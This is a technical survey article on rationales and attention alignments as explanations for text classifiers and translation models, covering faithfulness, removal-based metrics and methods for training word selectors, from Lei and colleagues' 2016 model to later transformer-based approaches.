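# Input rationales and input-output alignments as explanations for text classifiers and sequence-to-sequence models

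## What a rationale and an alignment say about a model

A rationale is a subset of the words in a text, offered as an explanation of how a model classified that text. An alignment is a set of weighted links between a model's input words and its output words, offered as an explanation of how the model generated a sequence such as a translation. Researchers in natural language processing use both because neural networks are hard to interpret. A network turns words into lists of numbers and combines those numbers many times, and the intermediate results don't look like reasons. A rationale or an alignment replaces this arithmetic with a short statement about words, but that statement can be false.

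*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) illustrates rationales with a beer review of about sixty words, whose writer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. The writer had expected something else and doubts that the beer is true to style, but finds it delicious, and then describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the carbonation and the aroma. If a model predicts five stars for look, its rationale should be the six-word colour phrase. Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and sufficient, where "sufficient" means that the model reaches nearly the same prediction from the selected words alone.

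Some researchers also use "rationale" for an explanation in free prose. In *From outputs to insights*, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) call these rationales abstractive and highlighted ones extractive. Only extractive rationales have to consist of words from the input, so anyone with access to the model can delete those words and see whether the prediction changes.

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) gives an alignment with seven links between the English sentence "And the program has been implemented" and its French translation, "Le programme a été mis en application". "The" is linked to "Le", "program" to "programme", "has" to "a" and "been" to "été". "Implemented" is linked to "mis", "en" and "application", and "And" has no links. Each link is either present or absent, whereas a neural translation model produces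 links of varying strength.

### What the two models compute

A text classifier takes a sequence of words $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$, represents each word as a vector, combines the vectors and returns a probability $m(x)_j$ for each class $j$. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and the explanation addresses which words raised that probability.

A translation model has to produce a whole sequence, and most neural ones do so with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors. The decoder then produces the translation one word at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

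$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Each step amounts to a classification whose classes are the words of the vocabulary, so a translation of seven words needs seven explanations. The English and French system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) has 30,000 such classes. In the formula, each step depends on both the source and the words $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ already generated (the target prefix). Links to the source sentence leave out the dependence on the prefix.

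Earlier encoder-decoders had to pack the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the decoder a fresh mixture of source vectors for every output word. Their encoder runs over the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the two results into a vector $h_j$ for each source position $j$. Before output word $i$, a small network compares the decoder's current state $s_{i-1}$ with every $h_j$ and returns a score $e_{ij}$. The scores become weights, and the weights determine the mixture $c_i$:

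$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

This mechanism is called attention. The weights for one output word are positive and, because of the division, sum to one over the source words. With three source words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for a whole translation form a table with a row for each output word and a column for each source word, which people display as an alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues encourage this use by describing $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$.

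Graded weights have a practical advantage over yes-or-no links. A yes-or-no alignment of "the man" with "l'homme" connects "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But a translator needs to see the noun to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". The trained model gave weight to both English words when its decoder produced the article.

The attention weight measures exactly how much of $h_j$ went into the mixture, but it is a much less certain measure of how much the *word* $x_j$ mattered, because the encoder has already spread information about the whole sentence across all the vectors. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out that attention in general has this problem, since the weighted sum is easy to interpret but the network underneath can mix words or move their content to other positions.

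### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness concerns whether the words in an explanation are the ones that mattered to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

The beer review shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose a classifier predicts five stars for look almost entirely because of the word "delicious". It could reasonably have learned to do this, since ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5% in the review data that Lei and colleagues used, which makes praise for the taste decent evidence about the look. Highlighting the colour phrase would then be plausible but unfaithful, because readers would accept it even though the prediction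 hardly depended on that phrase. Highlighting "delicious" would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a mistake because the word describes taste.

An explanation can help its users even if it is unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights wouldn't show how the model made those predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high, as when a judge consults a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the program's actual grounds.

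They therefore conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, arguing that a persuasive explanation benefits whoever gives it, whether or not the model was right.

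Nobody can look up a network's "true reasoning", so researchers have to test something else. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that jump about between near-identical inputs then count as unfaithful.
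- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Highlights and word scores depend on the last of these assumptions, which is not true of language in general. In "not bad", neither word expresses praise by itself. The first assumption is doubtful too, since a classifier that relies on "delicious" and one that relies on colour words could agree on nearly every review in a test set. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions for debate and do not endorse them. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose information. They therefore call for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness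 as "an open validation problem", with different indirect tests leading to conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

### Built in or computed afterwards

One response to the difficulty is to build the explanation into the model. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call such methods joint because the explaining part is trained together with the classifier, and they count attention among them. In the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues, which is also joint, one network selects words and another predicts from the selection. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, computed for a model that was trained without it. A common method takes the derivative of the prediction with respect to each input word's vector. If a small change in the vector causes a large change in the output, the word receives a high attribution score,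 which measures its influence on that output.

Madsen and colleagues see two opposed beliefs behind this division. One is that only models designed for explanation can be explained. The other is that ordinary networks can be explained too, though it may be very hard, and that methods for ordinary networks will be more widely useful. The second belief fits practice better, if only because companies mostly use off-the-shelf models and think about explanations later.

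Built-in explanations are attractive because the model's architecture limits what its output can depend on. When a predictor receives only the selected words, its output cannot depend directly on the others, so *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats such rationales as faithful by construction. This guarantee does not cover the network that selected the words, which had access to the full text. Attention comes with a weaker guarantee, since the weights apply to vectors that already mix several words. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post hoc ones. That seems right, because the architecture determines which numbers enter a calculation, but researchers still need to check that those numbers represent the words shown in the explanation.

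### Scoring a rationale by removal

The usual check is to take words away. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for a rationale $r$ and a predicted class $j$, where $x \setminus r$ means the text without the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure the drop in the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full text, whether or not that prediction was correct. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, since the probability should change little when only the rationale remains, and a high comprehensiveness score, since the probability should drop a lot when the rationale is removed.

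Suppose a classifier gives five stars a probability of 0.90 on the full beer review, 0.85 on the colour phrase alone, and 0.40 on the review without the phrase. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The phrase alone yields nearly the same probability as the full review, and the rest of the review does not make up for its removal. Two more invented classifiers, with the same colour phrase as the rationale, illustrate other possible results.

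| Classifier | Full text | Phrase alone | Phrase deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relies on the colour phrase | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| relies on "delicious" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| relies on either the colour or the "brilliant finish" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With the classifier that relies on "delicious", the plausible highlight fails both tests. In the last row, the colour phrase is enough for a confident prediction, but so is the other compliment, so deleting only one of them changes almost nothing. A low comprehensiveness score can thus mean that the rationale is wrong, or that it is right but incomplete. The score is negative when the deletion raises the probability, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive for words that are supposed to be the reason for the prediction.

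Attribution scores rank the words without selecting any, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked words as the rationale, keeping as many as people highlight on average in the dataset. The subtraction also works for translation, with $m(x)_j$ replaced by the probability of a single output word given the target prefix. How far to trust the two scores is less clear. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in this form with a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, and acknowledge that the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

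### Where the two ideas came from

Word alignment is the older idea, and it began as part of statistical translation rather than as an explanation of a model. Brown and colleagues at IBM wanted to translate French into English using statistics learned from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. Nobody had marked which words corresponded, so they treated the alignment as a hidden variable and defined the probability of a French sentence, given an English one, as a sum over all possible alignments. Six English and seven French words allow 42 links, and hence $2^{42}$ alignments, or about 4.4 trillion. If each French word links to at most one English word, $7^7$, or 823,543, remain. An alignment in this sense is a claim about two sentences, so people who know both languages can correct it. They have no special authority over the claim that a neural network *used* certain source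 words, because that is a claim about the network.

Attention made that difference less clear. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it to improve translation. They compared two models trained on sentences of up to 50 words using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The model without attention scored 17.82, and the one with attention scored 26.75. They then plotted the attention weights for four sentences. In one, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the strong weights ran in reverse order, as the French word order requires. They concluded that the alignments agreed well with intuition, which is evidence of plausibility.

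Rationales were first supplied by people to help train models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had 1,800 film reviews marked up with the phrases that would tell someone to see or avoid the film, on average 8.55 per review. They made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, then trained a linear classifier to score the original as a clearer example of its class than the copies by at least a set margin. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. (Comprehensiveness is the same comparison, used to evaluate a model rather than train it.) Their annotators often disagreed about what to highlight. One student marked about five phrases per review and another about ten. The second marked at least part of 69.6% of the first's phrases, while the first marked at least part of only 42.3% of the second's. One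 annotator even marked a few phrases as reasons for a positive verdict that another marked as reasons for a negative one.

Lei and colleagues also use highlighted words as rationales, but they train their model without human highlights. The selector, which chooses the words, and the predictor both learn from the star ratings alone.

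## Classifiers that select words and then predict from them

The 2016 model of Lei and colleagues is a select-then-predict model, in which the predictor receives only the words that the selector chooses. Such a selector is hard to train because it must either include a word in the rationale or leave it out, whereas neural networks learn through many small adjustments that each improve the result slightly. Much of the later research on these models is about avoiding that problem.

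### How the selector picks words

For a text of $l$ words, the selector produces a mask $z = (z_1, \dots, z_l)$, where $z_t = 1$ keeps word $t$ and $z_t = 0$ drops it. It first computes a probability for each word. One recurrent network (a network that reads word by word and carries a running summary along) goes through the text from left to right, and a second one goes from right to left. At word $t$ their two summaries, $\overrightarrow{h_t}$ and $\overleftarrow{h_t}$, together cover the whole text. The selector takes a weighted sum of them and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

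$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(W[\overrightarrow{h_t}; \overleftarrow{h_t}] + b\right)$$

The weights $W$ and the constant $b$ are learned. During training, the program draws each $z_t$ at random, as if flipping a biased coin for each word.

Lei and colleagues tried two versions of the selector. In the independent version, the coins have nothing to do with each other once the text is fixed, so the probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose "ruby" and "red" each have a probability of 0.5. The independent selector then keeps exactly one of them half of the time, even if keeping both or neither would be better. In the recurrent version, a further state $s_{t-1}$ summarises the picks made so far and helps to determine the next one:

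$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) = \sigma\left(W[\overrightarrow{h_t}; \overleftarrow{h_t}; s_{t-1}] + b\right)$$

This selector can learn to finish a phrase that it has started, or to skip a word that it has already picked elsewhere.

The predictor is also a recurrent network. It reads the kept words in order and converts its final state into a rating.

### What the training rewards

The training loss has two parts. The first is the squared difference between the reviewer's rating and the rating predicted from the rationale. A sufficient rationale should give the same prediction as the full text, but the loss doesn't include that comparison because the model predicts only from the rationale.

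With this part alone, the selector could simply keep every word. The second part is therefore a penalty on the mask:

$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first sum counts the kept words, and the second counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping words. In the beer-review experiment, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$.

In a seven-word text, the mask 0111000 keeps a single three-word phrase. It has two breaks, one where the phrase begins and one where it ends, so its penalty is $3\lambda_1 + 2 \times 2\lambda_1 = 7\lambda_1$. The mask 0101010 also keeps three words, but they are scattered, so it has six breaks and a penalty of $3\lambda_1 + 6 \times 2\lambda_1 = 15\lambda_1$.

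Lei and colleagues used values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0024 higher for the scattered mask than for the phrase. That is more than a quarter of the mean squared error of their best network for full texts, which was 0.0087 on ratings scaled between 0 and 1. Scattered words therefore have to improve the prediction noticeably to offset the extra penalty.

### Learning from sampled masks

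An average beer review has about 145 words and therefore $2^{145}$ possible masks, or roughly $4.5 \times 10^{43}$. That is too many to sum the training objective over, so Lei and colleagues sample a few masks for each review and use those instead.

For the predictor this is simple. Given a mask, its error has an ordinary derivative with respect to its parameters, and the program averages this derivative over the sampled masks. The selector is harder to train. Its parameters affect the cost only by changing which masks come up, and a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the sampled mask as it was. The derivative has to come from the probabilities instead. Write $\theta$ for the selector's parameters and $c(z)$ for the cost of a mask. The expected cost is $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(z)$, and since $c(z)$ does not contain $\theta$, its derivative is

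$$\sum_z c(z)\, \frac{\partial p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

This can't be estimated by drawing masks from the selector, because $p(z \mid x)$ no longer appears as a weight. It reappears with the identity $\partial p / \partial \theta = p \cdot \partial \log p / \partial \theta$:

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[c(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

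A few sampled masks are now enough to estimate the gradient. This method is called REINFORCE, or the score function estimator. Its estimates are correct on average, but individual ones can be far off.

An invented example with a single word shows how far an estimate from one sampled mask can be from the true derivative. Suppose the selector gives the word a score $a$ and keeps it with probability $\sigma(a) = 0.5$. The loss is 0.1 if the word is kept and 0.3 if it is dropped. The true derivative of the expected loss with respect to $a$ is −0.05, so training should raise $a$. If the sampled mask keeps the word, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If the mask drops the word, the estimate is $0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.15$. The two estimates average to −0.05, but half of the time the estimate has the wrong sign, and training makes the better choice, keeping the word, less likely.

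The estimate gets worse with a whole review, because every word receives credit or blame for a cost that depends on all the picks together. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) state in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of values drawn. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as a running average of recent costs. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from both costs makes both estimates exactly −0.05. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged because the derivative of $\log p$ averages to zero over the masks. However, no single baseline removes the noise for all real reviews. Lei and colleagues trained without such techniques but suggested them as an improvement.

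### The beer-review experiment

The data were 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. Lei and colleagues worried that the correlation between these ratings (63.5% on average, and 79.1% between taste and the overall rating) would confuse the model, so they built a de-correlated training set for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict the aspect's rating from the other four and selected the reviews with the largest errors, stopping when the correlation in the subset began to climb steeply. Each subset had 80,000 to 90,000 reviews. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even after this selection.

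They tested on 994 reviews in which people had labelled every sentence with the aspect or aspects it describes. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. They compared their two selectors with a linear classifier based on single words and word pairs, and with an attention model whose rationale was the words with the largest weights. All methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

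| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The recurrent selector also learned faster, but its final advantage over the independent one was at most 1.5 points. Both gave poor rationales early in training and improved later. In a separate run on all aspects together, the model used only a small part of each review, yet its error was close to that of the best full-text network.

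Precision measures plausibility because it compares the selected words with those people consider relevant. It is also lenient, since a rationale containing only commas and articles from the appearance sentence would score 100%, as would a single word from that sentence. If a classifier had learned to predict appearance from "delicious", a rationale consisting of that word would score 0%, even though it accurately showed what the classifier used.

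Lei and colleagues chose de-correlated reviews, in which the ratings of other aspects only weakly predict the target aspect's rating. This made the plausible words and the predictive words largely the same. It was a reasonable way to test whether a selector can find the right sentence without being trained on its location, but it doesn't show what the selector would pick on ordinary reviews, where the aspect ratings are correlated.

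### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

The second experiment used no human highlights and measured how useful the selected words were. AskUbuntu is a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where each question has a short title and a longer, detailed body. Lei and colleagues used 167,000 questions from the forum and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar. In this version, the predictor turns a question into a vector, and training makes the vectors of similar questions point in more similar directions.

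At test time, the model ranked 20 candidate questions for each query. The score was mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every similar question ranks above every dissimilar one. The settings were chosen using the development questions, so the test questions give the fairer comparison.

| Text used | Share of words | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
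| Independent selector | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent selector | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent selector | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent selector | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues treat the title as an upper bound, because it is a summary written by the person asking, and they conclude that their rationales come close to it. This is true on the development questions, but on the test questions the best rationale scored 2.6 points above the body and 4.4 below the title. A rationale of about seven words did slightly better than the whole body, so the selector evidently discards a lot of noise. Some rationales included error messages, which titles usually leave out but which help to identify people with the same problem.

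### Letting derivatives through the mask

REINFORCE uses only the total loss for each sampled mask, not how the predictor's error would change if a particular word became slightly more or less visible. Jang and colleagues and, independently, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, found a way to use that information. Their method separates the randomness from the selector's parameters and then softens the yes-or-no choice.

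Suppose the selector gives a word the probability $p$. The program draws a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u} > 0$$

This keeps the word with probability exactly $p$, and the only random quantity is $u$, which doesn't depend on the selector. The comparison with zero is still a jump, so the relaxed version replaces it with a smooth curve:

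$$\tilde{z} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $u = 0.4$, the sum in the brackets is 0.44. A temperature $\tau$ of 1 gives a mask value of 0.61, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99. The predictor receives the word's vector multiplied by this value. Every step is now smooth, so ordinary backpropagation can carry the gradient of the prediction error through the mask to the selector. The version for choices among more than two options is called Gumbel-softmax, after the noise it uses.

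Maddison and colleagues describe the derivatives of the softened problem as low in variance but biased, because they are not derivatives of the original yes-or-no problem. A lower temperature brings the softened problem closer to the original but makes the derivatives noisier, so Jang and colleagues usually begin with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one of their tests, networks with 200 yes-or-no units per layer filled in the lower halves of handwritten digits. REINFORCE reached a loss of 72.0 and Gumbel-softmax a better 58.5.

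With rationales, softening also means the predictor trains on scaled-down versions of words that the final mask will drop. The straight-through variant avoids this by using the hard 0 or 1 for the prediction and the soft value only for the derivative.

### Setting a target length

Gumbel-softmax makes the learning signal steadier but gives no new control over length. To select 10% of the words with the 2016 model, a user has to try values of $\lambda_1$ until the trained selector keeps about that many. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) addressed both problems with a new distribution for the mask values, called HardKuma.

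HardKuma gives values that are often exactly 0 or exactly 1 and otherwise lie in between. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector outputs these two parameters for every word. Three steps then turn an evenly drawn random number $u$ into a mask value $h$:

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = \ell + (r - \ell)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

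The second step stretches the range to run from $\ell$, a little below 0, to $r$, a little above 1. The third step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, $\ell = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, the outcomes for three values of $u$ are as follows.

| $u$ | $k$ | $t$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

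At these settings, the value is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Every step has a derivative almost everywhere, so training doesn't need REINFORCE.

The probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula, which makes length control possible. Adding up each word's probability of not getting 0 gives the expected number of kept words without any sampling. Bastings and colleagues add $\lambda(R - \rho)$ to the training loss, where $R$ is the expected share of words kept and $\rho$ is the target share. Training raises $\lambda$ while the selector keeps too much and lowers it when the selector keeps too little, so the user sets $\rho$ directly and doesn't have to choose $\lambda$. When the researchers tried this method on the 2016 model, training became unstable, and in some runs the selector kept every word.

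On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The HardKuma paper's re-implementation of the 2016 model reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% with the same shares of text. On film-review sentences with five classes, from very negative to very positive, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly and the 2016 model 42.2%, both with about 40% of the words. A network with access to the full text classified 47.4% correctly. Most of the words that HardKuma dropped were neutral. Its rationales are not always strictly yes-or-no, because even after training a word reaches the predictor at partial strength if an intermediate value is the most likely outcome for it.

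Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, chose another way of setting the length. An information bottleneck is a training goal that keeps as little information as possible about the input while retaining what helps to predict the label. In their version, the selector picks whole sentences. It pays a cost whenever the probability $p_j$ of keeping sentence $j$ departs from a fixed rate $\pi$:

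$$-\log q(y \mid z, x) + \beta \sum_j \left[p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1 - p_j)\log\frac{1 - p_j}{1 - \pi}\right]$$

The first term is the prediction error from the kept sentences, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\pi = 0.2$, the second term is 1.15 for a sentence with a keeping probability of 0.9, 0.09 for a probability of 0.05, and zero for a probability of 0.2. The penalty in the 2016 model always favours a shorter rationale, whereas the second term here also discourages keeping too little. Giving every sentence a probability of 0.2 would reduce the second term to zero but lead to poor predictions, so the first term pushes the selector to favour useful sentences.

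Paranjape and colleagues trained with Gumbel-softmax because they found REINFORCE unstable. They compared the bottleneck with a length penalty that applies only above the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the target was 20% of the sentences. The model selected 4% with the penalty and 22% with the bottleneck. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the target was 25%, and the model selected 11% with the penalty and 26% with the bottleneck.

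The bottleneck also predicted somewhat better, scoring 84.0 against 81.8 on film reviews. A model that read the full reviews scored 91.0, so predicting from part of the text still lowered the score, even with a steady length. The gap closed on three of five datasets when the selector also learned from human highlights for a quarter of the training examples.

### Selecting without random draws

The methods so far all draw masks at random during training, so two runs on the same data can end up with different selectors. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the draw. Their selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and a fixed calculation finds the mask with the best total score under a budget $B$. Leaving out a bonus that they add for keeping neighbouring words, the calculation is

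$$\max_z \sum_i \left(s_i z_i - \tfrac{1}{2} z_i^2\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le z_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i z_i \le B$$

Suppose three words have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and the budget is one word. The solution gives them mask values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The squared term allows these fractions, which let the solution change smoothly with the scores and have an exact derivative. The budget is a hard limit on the sum of the mask values, so no penalty weight needs tuning to enforce it. The bonus for neighbours replaces the old penalty on breaks.

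Guerreiro and Martins also ran the most informative comparison of these methods, training each one five times from different random starting points. With REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, the selector tended to choose either the whole text or nothing, so for these methods they fixed the length of the selection and took the highest-scoring stretch of consecutive words. The table gives the average over the five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant items found, and a perfect score is 1.

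| Method | Hotel reviews: classification F1 | Beer reviews: F1 against human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

REINFORCE still did poorly on the hotel reviews with a baseline, which works well in theory. HardKuma's classification performance was consistent across runs, but its rationales for the beer reviews ranged from matching the highlights almost perfectly to not matching them at all, because some runs produced empty rationales. A single good run, like the one that reached a precision of 98.1%, is therefore weak evidence of how the next run will do. SPECTRA varied less, but its rationales were not always more plausible.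 On the hotel reviews, the match with the highlights averaged 0.52 for HardKuma and 0.37 for SPECTRA.

Requiring the selected words to be consecutive can lower a classifier's score. On film reviews, REINFORCE scored 0.84 when it could keep the highest-scoring words regardless of position, and 0.65 when the words had to form one continuous stretch.

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) later used SPECTRA in *CREST* to choose which words to rewrite when turning a positive review into a negative one. They call it easier to train than the 2016 model and HardKuma, and value its simple control over rationale length. Guerreiro and Martins, who developed SPECTRA, also co-wrote *CREST*, so this assessment is not independent, but it agrees with the five-run comparison.

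Guerreiro and Martins applied the same calculation to links between the words of two sentences, for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A model with ordinary training got 0.5% of the pairs right where the second sentence did not follow from the first. After training with 30,000 added examples of this kind, it got 99.98% right. The extracted links looked much the same in both models. Links and highlights show which words the predictor received, but two predictors can give opposite answers from the same words.

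### Training one transformer for both jobs

Most of this work used recurrent networks, while text classification moved to transformers, which repeatedly update each word's vector by attending to the other words. Switching to transformers did not always improve select-then-predict models. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) used a recurrent network for HardKuma because it matched or beat versions built on BERT, a widely used transformer, even after tuning.

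*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces the two networks with a single transformer. It reads the full text once and outputs the class probabilities and a separate mask for each class. The classification part learns from full texts in the usual way. Training the masks takes three further steps.

1. The program blends each word's vector with an uninformative one according to the mask. A mask value of 0.8 for the correct class gives 80% of the word and 20% filler.
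2. It makes a second copy with the proportions reversed, so that the supposedly important words fade out.
3. It feeds both copies back into the same transformer. The mask is good if the first copy still leads to the correct class and the second gives that class only a small probability.

The updates change how the transformer produces masks but don't train it to classify the blended texts. Every step is differentiable, so the method needs neither random masks nor a temperature. It also has no separate predictor that must adapt to a changing selector. Brinner and Zarrieß list random sampling, the mutual dependence of selector and predictor, and the risk that the selected words become a code for the label among the main causes of unstable training.

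Each word can raise or lower the mask values of its neighbours, which helps the mask select phrases rather than scattered words. The transformer outputs a strength $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$ for word $i$, whose influence on a word at distance $d$ is $w_i \exp(-d^2/\sigma_i)$. Training favours a width of about 3, at which the next word receives 72% of the strength and the word after that 26%. Control over length is looser than in SPECTRA, because a penalty on the average mask value keeps the masks small but nothing caps their size. Users also have to choose a cut-off to turn the mask values into a list of words.

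The classifier was as accurate as an ordinary transformer. On film reviews its F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for the ordinary transformer and 0.930 for a transformer version of the 2016 model. On invasion biology abstracts, where the task was to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses, the scores were 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753, in the same order. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains over the ordinary transformer to chance variation between runs. The classifier's selected words also matched human highlights on the film reviews better than the 2016 model's did, with a word-level F1 of 0.466 against 0.449. However, Brinner and Zarrieß used human highlights on the validation data to decide which stage of training to keep, so the claim that the method needs no such supervision is slightly overstated.

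In the removal tests, comprehensiveness on the film reviews, averaged over rationales of different lengths, was better than for the 2016 design, at 0.851 against 0.210. The high score is partly a result of the third training step, which rewards masks for nearly the same thing that comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency on the biology abstracts, where lower is better, was worse than for the 2016 design, at 0.088 against −0.052.

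The method also loses the main appeal of a select-then-predict model, because its classifier reads the whole text and words outside the rationale can affect the prediction directly. Brinner and Zarrieß see this as an advantage, since the rationale then explains the classification instead of determining it. Researchers still have to test whether that explanation is correct, as they do with a post hoc explanation.

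## How the selected words can signal the label instead of explaining it

Because the predictor never sees the words that the selector leaves out, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, credit select-then-predict models with "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. What the architecture guarantees is weaker than that. With $g$ for the selector and $f$ for the predictor, the model computes

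$$z = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(z \odot x)$$

where $z \odot x$ is the text with the vectors of all dropped words set to zero. Two texts with the same selected words in the same positions therefore get the same prediction, whatever else they contain. But the selector computes $z$ from the whole text, so a word outside the rationale can still change the prediction by changing which words end up inside it.

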